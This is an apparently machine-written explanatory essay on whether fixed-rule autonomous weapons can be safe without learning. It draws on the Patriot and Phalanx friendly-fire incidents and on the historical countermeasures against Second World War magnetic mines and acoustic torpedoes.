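# Autonomous weapons with fixed rules: whether they can be safe without learning, and how adversaries adapt to them

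## What a fixed-rule weapon is, and the argument that it will be circumvented

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Such weapons long predate the present interest in artificial intelligence (AI). They include missiles that home on radar transmitters, and the Phalanx and Patriot missile defences when their crews leave them in automatic mode. The older types attack according to a fixed rule set, which consists of conditions that engineers wrote in advance and that the weapon cannot change. Critics argue that an enemy will eventually work out these conditions and get around them, so a safe weapon must be able to learn. Others answer that a learning weapon is harder to predict and gives the enemy something new to tamper with.

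The dispute is relevant to current policy. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine and wrote that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not currently select or strike targets autonomously.

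### What counts as autonomous

The definition above is close to the one in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a US Department of Defense policy directive. That definition includes weapons that an operator can override, as long as they can attack without waiting for the operator. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has chosen. A model of tank is too general to count as a specific group, so a missile ordered to attack any tank of one model inside a valley is autonomous, even if its software is crude.

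Not everyone accepts this. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) described a field with no agreed definition of the term. The American wording may also have changed. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, and that deadline passed in September.

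Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that the standard definition is too broad for most purposes because it covers everything from purely mechanical devices, such as landmines, to the most sophisticated AI. That breadth is useful for the question of fixed rules because it puts the weapons to be compared under one heading. Some narrower definitions refer to a weapon's ability to change itself. The philosophers Taddeo and Blanchard, whom Lundgren and Wood quote, require that an autonomous weapon can change its own "internal states" and add that it may also be able to change its "transition rules". Lundgren and Wood object that including learning in the field in the definition settles the legal debate in advance, since nobody could test such a weapon adequately.

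A weapon's state is what it is doing now, such as searching, tracking or attacking. Its transition rules are the conditions under which it moves from one state to another. A fixed-rule weapon keeps the same transition rules however often it changes state.

### Perception, decision and four kinds of learning

Before an autonomous weapon attacks an object its sensors detect, it must identify the object and determine whether it may attack it. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets. Iron Dome's radar picks out and identifies objects (perception), and the system then uses properties such as direction and speed to determine whether an object is a viable target (decision). "Decision" here means only a test whose result releases the weapon or holds it back.

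Engineers can build the two parts differently. A learned model, which is software fitted to examples, might label an object "tank" with a score of 0.94, and a written rule might then permit an attack on tanks scoring above 0.9 inside a marked area. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), from the International Committee of the Red Cross, records that a speaker at a 2014 expert meeting expected future military systems to be hybrids of roughly this sort, combining deterministic rules with probabilistic reasoning. In such a hybrid, a faultless rule can still permit an attack on the wrong target if the model gives it a false label.

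So asking whether a weapon "uses machine learning" settles little. It matters more what can change after deployment, and who changes it. Take a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a radar and then dives into it. It could work in any of four ways:

- Written rules. Engineers list the signals that the munition may attack, and its software compares each incoming signal with the list. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024), a study of software agents for wargames, describes the general type: if-then rules, an engine that applies them, deterministic behaviour that people can inspect, and no learning from new data.
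- A frozen model. Engineers fit a model to recordings of many radars. The model sorts signals that nobody listed, but it stays as it is once the munition enters service.
- A model that people update between missions. They collect new recordings, refit the model, test it and load the new version.
- Learning in the field. The munition revises its own model or rules during operation, and no human approves the change.

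A weapon's decision function is everything that turns a sensor reading into "attack" or "hold fire". Written rules and a frozen model both keep this function constant and differ only in how engineers arrived at it. An update replaces it with another function that people have approved. Learning in the field is different because each reading helps to produce the next function, and in war the enemy supplies some of the readings.

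Authors classify autonomous weapons differently. *Machine Learning Weapons* (2020), a legal article, treats weapons with machine learning capabilities as a separate problem because they may break with the idea that a human operator controls a weapon's effects, which is deeply embedded in international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) groups together all autonomous weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions, so a weapon with a frozen model falls in the same class as a munition that changes its own model in flight. This makes it easy for readers to mistake an objection to one for an objection to the other.

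### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the case against fixed rules runs as follows.

1. Adversaries observe a weapon and adapt to it.
2. The weapon's rule set is finite and fixed.
3. War produces cases that the authors of the rules did not foresee.
4. So an adversary will eventually find, or create, a case in which the rules give the wrong answer. The rules have then been circumvented.
5. Circumvention makes the weapon unsafe.

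Critics usually add that a safe weapon must therefore learn.

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument in one place. The closest version comes from outside the weapons debate, in Kott and Guarino's *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture* (2018), which describes software that defends military networks against malware. Kott and Guarino argue that because the enemy's malware and techniques could evolve rapidly, the agent "must be capable of autonomous learning". This covers premise 1 and the final conclusion, but little of the reasoning between them. Mistakes by such an agent also do not normally kill bystanders. The agent can gain its experience in real confrontations or in exercises and simulations, so even Kott and Guarino do not rely entirely on learning during the fight.

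*Artificial Intelligence Approaches To UCAV Autonomy* (2017), a paper on unmanned combat aircraft, states premises 2 and 3 more clearly. It considers an aircraft that would replan its route when it detects an interceptor and add targets to its own list. The paper calls written rules impractical for this because the possibilities multiply and because engineers tie each rule to a specific set of sensors. However, it treats the enemy as part of the aircraft's surroundings, not as someone studying the rules, and it promises that learning will make the aircraft more capable, not safer.

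Premise 1 is generally accepted. In 2012 the Department of Defense required testing to show that its weapons work "against adaptive adversaries", and in 2023 it added that these adversaries would be "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Scharre (2023), of the think tank Center for a New American Security, noted that the 2023 text is also weaker, because the measures once had to "ensure" this performance and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" in it. The words "realistic and practicable" matter for step 4 because a flaw helps an enemy only if the enemy can find it and has the means to exploit it while the weapon is still in service.

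Premise 2 is ambiguous, because "fixed" can mean that the weapon cannot change its rules or that nobody can. A fixed-rule weapon cannot change its own rules by definition, but people can change the rules in most software. The Department of Defense allows an autonomous weapon to be fielded only if people can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. If engineers can replace the rules before the enemy exploits them, the eventual circumvention that the argument predicts may never happen.

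The critics are right about premise 3, with one qualification. Twenty yes-or-no conditions give 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million, and no team writes a rule for each. But a last line that reads "in all other cases, hold fire" ensures that the rules produce an answer for every possible input. An unforeseen case is then one where that answer is one the team would have rejected, and many of these wrong answers will be failures to fire.

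The first four steps also apply to a frozen model, because it too is finite and fixed. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warns that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment will give confident but wrong outputs in another, and that adversaries will exploit this. A contributor to the Texas National Security Review's *Policy Roundtable Artificial Intelligence and International Security* had earlier called AI algorithms "brittle" outside the settings they were designed for. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) describes a way an enemy might learn how a frozen model behaves. Developers often save effort by retraining only a small part of an existing model, so the original's weaknesses can pass into the weapon.

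So if the argument works, it applies to any system that stays the same, whether engineers wrote it by hand or fitted it to data. The final conclusion also assumes that learning closes gaps faster than it opens new ones, a premise its defenders seldom state.

### Evasion, redirection and what "safe" means

Step 5 should distinguish between two kinds of circumvention that it treats alike, evasion and redirection. In evasion, the adversary keeps the weapon from attacking a real target. For example, a radar crew can switch off its transmitter so that the loitering munition finds nothing to attack. Redirection makes the weapon attack the wrong thing, for instance because the adversary has made another object meet the conditions in the rules.

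Evasion is mainly a military failure, because the owner wastes a munition and the target survives. Redirection can kill civilians or friendly troops. The Department of Defense's terms reflect this distinction. It defines "failure" as any loss of intended function, and lists decoys, jamming and spoofing among the causes. The narrower term, "unintended engagement", means the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack, including excessive collateral damage. The department's directive aims to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels, and rules out doing so with a weapon that never fires.

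Evasion and redirection do not separate perfectly into harmless and dangerous failures. When a defensive weapon holds fire against an incoming rocket, the evasion harms the people underneath, who may well be civilians. A decoy in an empty field redirects the weapon but wastes only the munition. Still, the distinction changes what critics have to prove. A long record of enemies evading fixed rules would show that such weapons lose their usefulness, but to show that they are dangerous, critics need cases of redirection, or of defences that failed to protect the people behind them.

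People use "safe" in at least three senses. It can mean that the weapon makes few errors when nobody interferes with it, that the harm stays bounded when somebody does, or that the weapon obeys its commanders, including when they tell it to stop. Official texts include all three under other names. The Department of Defense asks for AI that is "reliable" within well-defined uses and "governable", so that people can disengage or deactivate it, and separately asks for resilience against adversarial attacks and spoofing. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 calls for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable, controllable and protected from unauthorized interference, according to the summary in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026).

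A weapon can be safe in one sense and unsafe in another. A munition that has never misidentified a radar on the test range may still be easy to lure, and one that resists every known lure may be impossible to recall once its radio link fails. The argument from circumvention is about whether harm stays bounded when an adversary interferes. It has little bearing on reliability under test conditions or obedience to the commander. Critics propose learning in the field as a remedy, but of the three kinds of safety, this most threatens obedience, because the weapon's rules may change between launch and attack.

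### The case for the simple weapon

The opposing thesis is that a simple, narrow weapon is safer because people can predict what it will do. *US Military Updates Autonomous Killer Robot Policy*, an opinion piece in Mind Matters whose writer also wrote the book *The Case for Killer Robots*, sums this up as "keep it simple". It argues that the number of contingencies can grow exponentially with a system's complexity, and that the unintended consequences grow too. Its example of good design is the Harpy, a loitering munition that waits until an enemy radar illuminates it, then homes in on the signal and destroys the installation, and has no other job.

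*Artificial Intelligence Approaches To UCAV Autonomy* uses much the same arithmetic to argue against written rules, concluding that they cannot keep up with the job. The opinion piece instead concludes that people should narrow the job until the rules can handle it.

At the meeting that the ICRC recorded, a speaker on robotics supported this, saying that machines repeating actions by specific rules may be more predictable and that uncertainty grows as the rules become less strict. The ICRC also observed that the autonomous weapons then in use mostly had narrow tasks, attacked objects and not people, and operated in simple surroundings. Their record is therefore hard to interpret, because it reflects these narrow uses as much as the fixed rules. Some participants doubted that anyone could ensure armed forces would use such weapons only under those conditions.

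Other writers have the same preference because they distrust learning. Some years ago the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, advised militaries to avoid machine learning exposed to an adversary's input until researchers understand the attacks better. Its warning also covers frozen models, which no longer learn. *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield* (2019) warns more narrowly that some of the examples a machine learns from in combat may be deliberate deceptions. A 2016 essay on the Oxford Politics Blog objects that nobody can properly test a machine that keeps changing, and that an adversary might hijack a learning weapon and turn it on friendly troops.

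The weak point of the thesis is that a deterministic rule gives the same answer to the same input, so an enemy who has worked out the rule can predict the weapon as well as its owner can. That consistency does give the simple weapon a good claim to few errors and to obedience, at least in the sense of doing what it was programmed to do. Whether harm stays bounded when an enemy interferes depends on how much a successful trick can achieve. An enemy who fools a weapon like the Harpy can send it only into something that transmits like a radar. This leaves few possible victims, but they include civilian airports, which also run radars.

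## How a fixed rule set decides to fire

Most fixed-rule weapons compare a handful of measurements with limits that people chose beforehand. For example, an air-defence gun might have one rule: attack any object that is moving faster than 250 metres per second, is approaching, and gives no friendly reply to an identification signal. Real weapons have longer rules, but this one is enough to show how a radar echo leads to a shot and where mistakes can occur.

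### From echo to shot

The radar first has to detect something. It receives echoes from aircraft, but also from waves, rain and birds, and its own electronics add noise. The software treats an echo as an object only if its strength passes a threshold. A low threshold lets noise register as objects that do not exist, while a high one makes the radar miss small or distant objects. If noise alone passes the threshold once in a million measurements, a radar that takes a million measurements a second will report one false object per second, on average. These errors also vary with location. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, a US Naval War College paper on automated defences, notes that turbulent air and a cluttered coastline can make a ship's radar register contacts that are not there, or miss real ones.

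Next, the software links successive detections into a track, the path of a single object. A simple tracker calculates the object's speed from this path. An object 12,000 metres away at one moment and 11,700 metres away a second later is closing at 300 m/s. But if each position can be wrong by 50 metres, the two errors together can make the calculated speed wrong by 100 m/s. Over ten seconds, the same errors can change the calculated speed by only 10 m/s, but the object comes three kilometres closer in that time. Many radars also measure speed directly, from the change in the echo's frequency, but more certainty still usually takes more time.

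To classify the track, the software compares the object's speed, height, heading, angle of descent, and any signals it emits with stored profiles. The software also sends a coded query, which a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. Militaries call this identification friend or foe (IFF), although it can positively identify only friends. An object that doesn't reply may be an enemy, a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder, or a friendly aircraft whose codes the battery never loaded. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, a transponder that is broken or accidentally switched off could be enough to trigger friendly fire.

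Then the attack rule applies. Four objects approaching the gun give these results:

| Object | Speed | Friendly reply | Result | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy missile | 600 m/s | No | Attack | Yes |
| Friendly jet | 300 m/s | Yes | Hold fire | Yes |
| Friendly jet diving, transponder failed | 300 m/s | No | Attack | No |
| Hostile drone | 50 m/s | No | Hold fire | No |

The software works as written in every row, and no bug caused the last two results. Scharre (2016) observes more generally in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that autonomous systems do exactly what people programmed them to do, which makes them both reliable and maddening.

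Changing the limit does not remove the problem. If engineers lower it to 40 m/s, the rule covers the drone but also helicopters and light aircraft. Raising it to 400 m/s excludes the diving jet, along with any missile slower than that. Engineers can add conditions, such as a minimum angle of descent, but each one excludes some real threats as well as some friendly aircraft. Even a limit of 250 m/s is awkward because airliners cruise at about that speed.

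The operator is the last check on whether the weapon fires. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it. Being able to stop it helps only if the operator has time to act. Scharre measures a weapon's "damage potential" by how hazardous its task is and how long people need to correct a failure. Older versions of the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships, fired 50 rounds a second, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. At that rate, the gun would fire 100 rounds if an operator took two seconds to notice a mistake and stop it.

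### The rules in service

Phalanx is the real weapon most like the toy rule. The US Navy has used it against incoming missiles since the 1970s, and it fires on its own when a threat leaves no time for a human to respond. The Congressional Research Service's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2016 briefing for the US Congress, describes defences of this kind as weapons that "simply shoot down objects that meet strictly defined criteria".

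A similar system on land, C-RAM, protects bases from rockets and mortar shells. At a 2016 ICRC meeting, a speaker explained that its computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and uses them to work out where it may fire. The commander switches it on for limited periods, and its rounds self-destruct if they miss. A speaker said that nobody had reported any collateral damage in 11 years. The firing zones and the commander's control over when the system runs contributed as much to this good record as the rule for recognising a shell.

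Aegis, which connects the radar and missiles of American cruisers and destroyers, uses a much larger set of rules. Montgomery describes them as if-then "doctrine statements" about a track's position, course, speed, identity and IFF response. The crew writes them before a deployment and should revise them when the ship moves to a region with different threats. Aegis can go from detection to launch unaided, but the Navy keeps a person between the two steps, and a keyed Fire Inhibit Switch physically disables the launchers. The rules themselves are one reason for this caution, as the operators Montgomery interviewed distrusted the automatic mode partly because they did not understand how the doctrine statements interact. This weakens the argument for choosing written rules because they are predictable, since people can read each statement and still fail to foresee what dozens of them will do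 together.

Patriot applies similar tests to speed, altitude and IFF replies. According to MIT Technology Review, its computers sort tracks into types and show them to the operators as icons. Each interceptor carries its own radar for the final approach.

The Harpy responds to radar emissions rather than motion. An influence mine waits in the water until a passing ship disturbs the magnetic field, sound level or water pressure around it, and explodes if the disturbance matches its settings. The Congressional Research Service describes a related weapon, the encapsulated torpedo, which sits in a guarded area and launches at hostile ships that enter.

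Most of these weapons work where there are few civilians, against targets that resemble little else, in engagements that last seconds or minutes. A shell arriving at a base, for example, has a distinctive path and carries no people. The Congressional Research Service suggests that defensive systems cause little controversy because people specify the targets narrowly in advance and the weapon can do little except shoot at them. Mines and encapsulated torpedoes fit this description less well. They may wait long after the person who set them has left, and the torpedo has to distinguish between ships more finely if merchant ships use the same water.

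### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general air-defence role, but its crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home on radar transmitters. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success. Patriot also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. No enemy had set out to exploit its rules in either shootdown.

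The first aircraft, a British Tornado, was descending towards an air base in Kuwait early on 23 March 2003, local time. A Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the crew. The IFF query got no answer, the crew fired, and their missile killed both men on board the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, found that the Patriot's criteria for identifying such a threat were "very broad" because they were based on the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent.

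This case matches the third row of the table almost exactly. The aircraft's transponder had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The battery also had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, possibly because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. For the same reason, the crew had only a partial picture of the traffic around them. They had about a minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

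The American investigation concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and in line with existing procedures, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Two people died even though the software and the crew had both followed their criteria. The British inquiry said the criteria should be "much tauter" and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Fewer friendly aircraft could then have matched, but the system might have missed a missile nobody knew Iraq had.

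The second case is harder to reconstruct because the accounts conflict. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to US Central Command's version, as related in *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* (Newdick, 2026), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the centre that coordinated air defence, which made the same mistake. A second battery then made it too. The agreement made everyone more confident, and the centre ordered two missiles launched. The second battery was a poor check on the first, however, because both were of the same type and were watching the same aircraft.

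In Hawley's account, the radar had produced a false missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. After the Tornado incident, commanders had begun keeping launchers on standby so that a person could check again before any shot. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

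If Hawley is right, the error arose at detection, before classification, so the system would have applied even perfect criteria for a ballistic missile to false measurements. The safeguard also failed, because the switch meant to give people a veto triggered the launch instead. According to Central Command, the error arose in classification and people played a larger part in the launch. In both accounts, the soldiers believed they were shooting at a missile.

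The Defense Science Board named three shortcomings behind the Patriot incidents. Identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries had too little information about the aircraft around them. The system also operated largely automatically, and crews had learned to trust its software, an approach that would have suited a heavy missile attack but not this war. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had also become worse at following other air traffic because their training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years.

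None of the official remedies involved a weapon that learns. The British inquiry asked for narrower criteria, and the Defense Science Board asked for working IFF, safe return corridors for aircraft, and more operator control. According to Hawley, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence, which left too little time to stop most ballistic missiles. Iraq, however, had none left to fire by then.

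### The gun that fired at chaff

The 1991 Phalanx incident did less damage, and its details are less certain. WW2DB's *25 Feb 1991* dates it to 25 February, when Iraq fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile at the American battleship Missouri, which was shelling Iraqi positions ashore. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm* reports that flares and chaff (a cloud of radar-reflecting material) confused the missile's guidance, and that the British destroyer Gloucester shot the missile down.

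The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places the accident after the Silkworm attack, during a false alarm. Another British ship saw smoke from a burning oil well and warned of a second missile. Missouri fired chaff, which fell between it and the frigate Jarrett. Jarrett's Phalanx, already set to engage automatically, locked on to the chaff and fired, and some of its rounds hit Missouri. The Navy called the damage superficial. Military Wiki's *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)*, a weaker source, reports four hits from two to three miles away and no injuries, but places the shooting during the Silkworm attack. The War Zone's sequence is more plausible because it also explains why Jarrett's gun did not fire at the Silkworm, which was out of range.

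On either account, the gun's own side redirected it by accident. A drifting cloud of chaff would fail the toy rule's speed test, so either the real criteria were looser or the radar measured the cloud wrongly. The published accounts do not establish which. The position of a battleship behind the chaff mattered as much as the misidentification, because a rule about an object's movement does not cover what lies behind the object.

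Five years later, in a 1996 exercise under clear skies, a Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft instead of the radar-reflecting banner the crew was meant to hit. According to The War Zone, the crew got the aircraft in their sights, so people may have contributed more to the mistake than the gun's rules did.

### Why a good record does not travel

A rule can be very accurate per aircraft and still direct a large share of its attacks at the wrong targets, as Patriot's wartime record shows. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down two aircraft, roughly one per 20,500 sorties. But it engaged only nine real missiles, so two of its 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft.

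The share of attacks that hit real enemies is

H·d / (H·d + F·e)

where H is the number of hostile objects, d the chance that the rule accepts a hostile one, F the number of friendly flights, and e the chance that it accepts a friendly one by mistake. With H = 9, d = 1, F = 41,000 and e = 1/20,500, this gives 9/11, or 82 percent. Had Iraq fired 900 missiles, the same rule with the same error rate would have been right in 900 of 902 attacks, or 99.8 percent. Had it fired none, every attack would have been a mistake. Two shootdowns are too few to estimate an error rate with any precision, and they had different causes, but the effect does not depend on the exact number. The Defense Science Board made the same point in words: with millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, even very unlikely failures could be expected to kill someone.

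Patriot's history is an unusually direct test of what happens when rules that suited one environment are used in another. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that they had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There was little else to hit at that altitude, and commanders in a nuclear war would have tolerated a great deal of error. Patriot worked in the lower atmosphere, among ordinary aircraft. Studies Hawley worked on before 1984 found its rules too "brittle" for this, and the Army's early guidance was to avoid the automatic mode. Its apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 changed minds. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about reliance on automation, and after the shootdowns a member of the Army's investigating team told him that it had "predicted everything".

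Other defences are similarly sensitive to their surroundings. A speaker at the ICRC's 2016 meeting said that Iron Dome had intercepted nearly 90 percent of its targets but had sometimes mistaken friendly aircraft for threats. The success rate against rockets does not measure how often a system makes that mistake.

People struggle in crowded airspace too, so adding an operator does not by itself solve the problem. In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Montgomery writes that, according to the ship's records, Aegis had the correct civilian identification and showed the aircraft climbing steadily, but the crew, during a gun battle with speedboats, reported a military code and mistook it for a fighter. Montgomery suggests that the passengers might have lived had the crew relied on the machine. Aegis's measurements were correct, but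 what it would have done without the crew depended on the doctrine statements loaded that day. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that in December 2024 another cruiser, Gettysburg, fired at two friendly jets in the Red Sea and hit one. The ship had been fending off missiles and drones, and mistook the jets for more of them.

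At sea, speed, heading and an unanswered identification query separate a missile from almost everything else near a ship. On land, these measurements don't separate enemies from everyone else, which adds to the difficulty created by the ratio of friends to enemies. A lorry carrying soldiers and one carrying vegetables travel along a road at the same speed in the same direction, and if either is sent a query, it has no transponder to answer it.

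## How adversaries have found out and defeated fixed rules

The Patriot and Phalanx accidents happened without an enemy trying to exploit the weapons' rules. To exploit such rules, an enemy has to work out roughly what the weapon responds to, then find a way to change what its sensors measure. Navies did this repeatedly during the Second World War against mines and torpedoes that used simple physical rules to attack ships. Many of the steps can be dated from published histories.

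### Finding the rule

The easiest method is to watch what the weapon attacks. The air-defence gun described earlier attacks anything that approaches faster than 250 m/s and doesn't send a friendly reply. An enemy who keeps losing missiles to it, but never slow drones, can guess that speed matters. He doesn't need to know the exact limit to get past the gun with drones that fly at 50 m/s.

Capturing a weapon gives better information, because engineers can take it apart and measure its settings. An adversary can also provoke a response by sending something expendable towards the weapon and recording what happens. The number of attempts needed depends on the rule. Scharre calls exploiting predictable behaviour "behavioral hacking" and gives an example from finance. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market through high-frequency trading algorithms. Five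 years earlier, such algorithms had reacted to one another at great speed during a crash. How much the trader contributed to the crash is disputed.

Adversaries often know a good deal about a weapon before they first meet it. They question prisoners and run spies, and their own laboratories may be working on the same device.

### Five kinds of countermeasure

Someone who knows the gun's rule, even approximately, has five main options:

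- Stay under a threshold. An aircraft that approaches at 200 m/s never meets the speed condition.
- Imitate an excluded class. A missile that sends a convincing friendly reply is exempt from attack. If the law protects the class being imitated, as it does ambulances, this can also be a war crime.
- Present decoys. A cheap target drone that flies fast enough will draw fire.
- Exhaust the weapon. If more objects arrive than the gun has ammunition for, the last ones get through.
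- Trigger it against the wrong object. If jamming blocks a friendly jet's reply, the gun will attack the jet.

The first two are forms of evasion, and decoys and false triggers are forms of redirection. Exhaustion combines both, because the gun uses up its ammunition on worthless targets and then cannot fire at real ones.

### Magnetic mines

A steel ship concentrates the Earth's magnetic field around its hull. Germany's magnetic mine lay on the seabed and held a pivoted magnetic needle. When a ship passed overhead, the stronger field tipped the needle, which closed a circuit and set off the charge. The rule was, in effect, to explode if the field changed by more than a set amount in the direction a ship would change it.

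The British learned in stages how German magnetic mines were triggered. Their ordinary sweeps cut the cables of moored mines, so they did not work against mines lying on the seabed. On 3 October 1939 a merchant ship sank off Swansea in a channel that had been swept many times, and another vessel sank there the next day. Stanley (2020) writes in *Minesweeping in the Second World War* that these losses made it clear that the mines were magnetic. But the Navy already understood that it needed to know the mine's settings to build an effective sweep, and the losses did not reveal them. During the autumn, mines were sinking four or five merchant ships a day, and the Port of London could barely stay open.

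Capturing a magnetic mine was dangerous, and the trawler Mastiff sank on 20 November while trying to recover one. A few days later the Germans mistakenly dropped mines from the air into shallow water at Shoeburyness, where the tide uncovered them. *"De-Gaussing" Ships in New Zealand*, an account from 1940, dates the drop to the evening of 22 November, while the Australian War Memorial gives the 23rd. Artillerymen stationed nearby fired a few shots at one mine, luckily without effect, before telling the Admiralty. Lieutenant Commander John Ouvry's team then disarmed two mines, and the physicist Albert Wood and two assistants dismantled a fuse at Portsmouth.

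The main defence was degaussing, or cancelling a ship's magnetic effect. Electricians ran a coil of cable around the hull, and the current in it produced an opposing field. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mine explodes when the magnetic field changes by 10 units and a ship changes it by 30. A coil that cancels 25 leaves a change of 5, which is too small to set off the mine. *The magnetic field of a ship and its neutralization by coil degaussing* (Potts, 1946) reports that the order to fit coils to all ships came in November 1939, after a successful trial on one ship. If the order followed the examination of the captured mine, it came within a week.

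Much of this speed came from preparation. Kelly (1946) records in *Historical introduction to degaussing* that the British had been experimenting with the method since 1937, on models and full-sized ships. They were also lucky, because the German needle was the kind of trigger that degaussing defeats most easily.

In March 1940 the Evening Post's *"D.G." Fitting* reported that installing a coil to protect a ship from magnetic mines took between one and 20 days. A quicker method, called wiping, was to drag a cable carrying about 2,000 amps along the hull, but the effect wore off as the ship travelled. Workers wiped more than 400 ships in four days before the Dunkirk evacuation, according to *magnestism and mines*, from the British diving club BSAC. A magnetic mine still sank the Mona's Queen on 29 May 1940, and there are doubts about how well some of the wiping had worked.

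Degaussing evades a mine by keeping a ship's magnetic field below the threshold that triggers it. The British also used redirection, setting mines off at a safe distance from ships. In January 1940 HMS Borde, a converted coal ship, began trials with a 450-ton electromagnet in her bows for this purpose. The first mine she set off exploded 40 yards from the hull and damaged her. Towed electric cables proved more practical, and in March the Navy decided to fit them to every minesweeper that could carry them.

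Germany then changed the rules. By Stanley's account, in May 1940 it introduced mines with a different magnetic polarity, so sweepers had to cover the same water twice. In August the British found mines with arming delays and ship counters. A mine set to a count of six ignores the first five ships, or the first five passes of a sweeper, and explodes at the sixth. The counter is as fixed and simple as the rest of the rule, but it makes provoking the mine much less informative, because a pass without an explosion no longer means that the water is safe. HMS Bushwood needed four days in Swansea Bay to confirm what was happening.

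German engineers also lowered the threshold, and Potts dates the much more sensitive mines to 1941 onwards. In the invented numbers, a mine that explodes at 4 units would explode under a ship whose coil reduces its field to 5. By January 1942 the US Navy was worried about a mine that responded to four milligauss, less than one percent of the Earth's field in British waters. According to a memorandum quoted by the Naval Submarine League, there was little hope of protecting most ships in shallow water, and the fleet would have to rely "largely on sweeping".

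Meanwhile Germany had started to use acoustic mines, which appeared in the Thames Estuary in October 1940. The British could tell that sound triggered them because German aircraft switched off their engines while dropping them, and the ships they hit were the faster, noisier ones. The Navy told ships in shallow water to keep below nine knots, which left them more exposed to aircraft and submarines. After one of the mines washed ashore in Wales late in October, engineers built a sweep around a vibrating hammer, and the Navy was fitting it widely before the end of the year.

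### Acoustic torpedoes

The German acoustic torpedo of 1943 steered itself towards the noise of a ship's propellers. In *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, Ilachinski (2017) describes it as effectively the first autonomously guided munition.

The Allies expected the German acoustic torpedo. According to *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, a chapter of the US Navy's wartime operations research, intelligence reports had shown by early 1943 that the weapon was in production and had run successfully the previous summer. Allied engineers were developing similar torpedoes, so they could infer how it probably worked. They assumed that it compared the sound on its left and right sides and put the rudder hard over whenever one side was louder by a certain margin, perhaps three decibels. It would have to use the ratio of the two sounds, because the absolute strength of the sound varies too much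 with distance.

A rule of this kind has no upper limit on how loud a ship can be, so the Allies towed a noisemaker louder than the ship. They already had a suitable device from the war against acoustic mines, a pair of steel bars that clashed together as water flowed between them. A British version using pipes was 20 decibels louder than a ship, or a hundred times the acoustic power.

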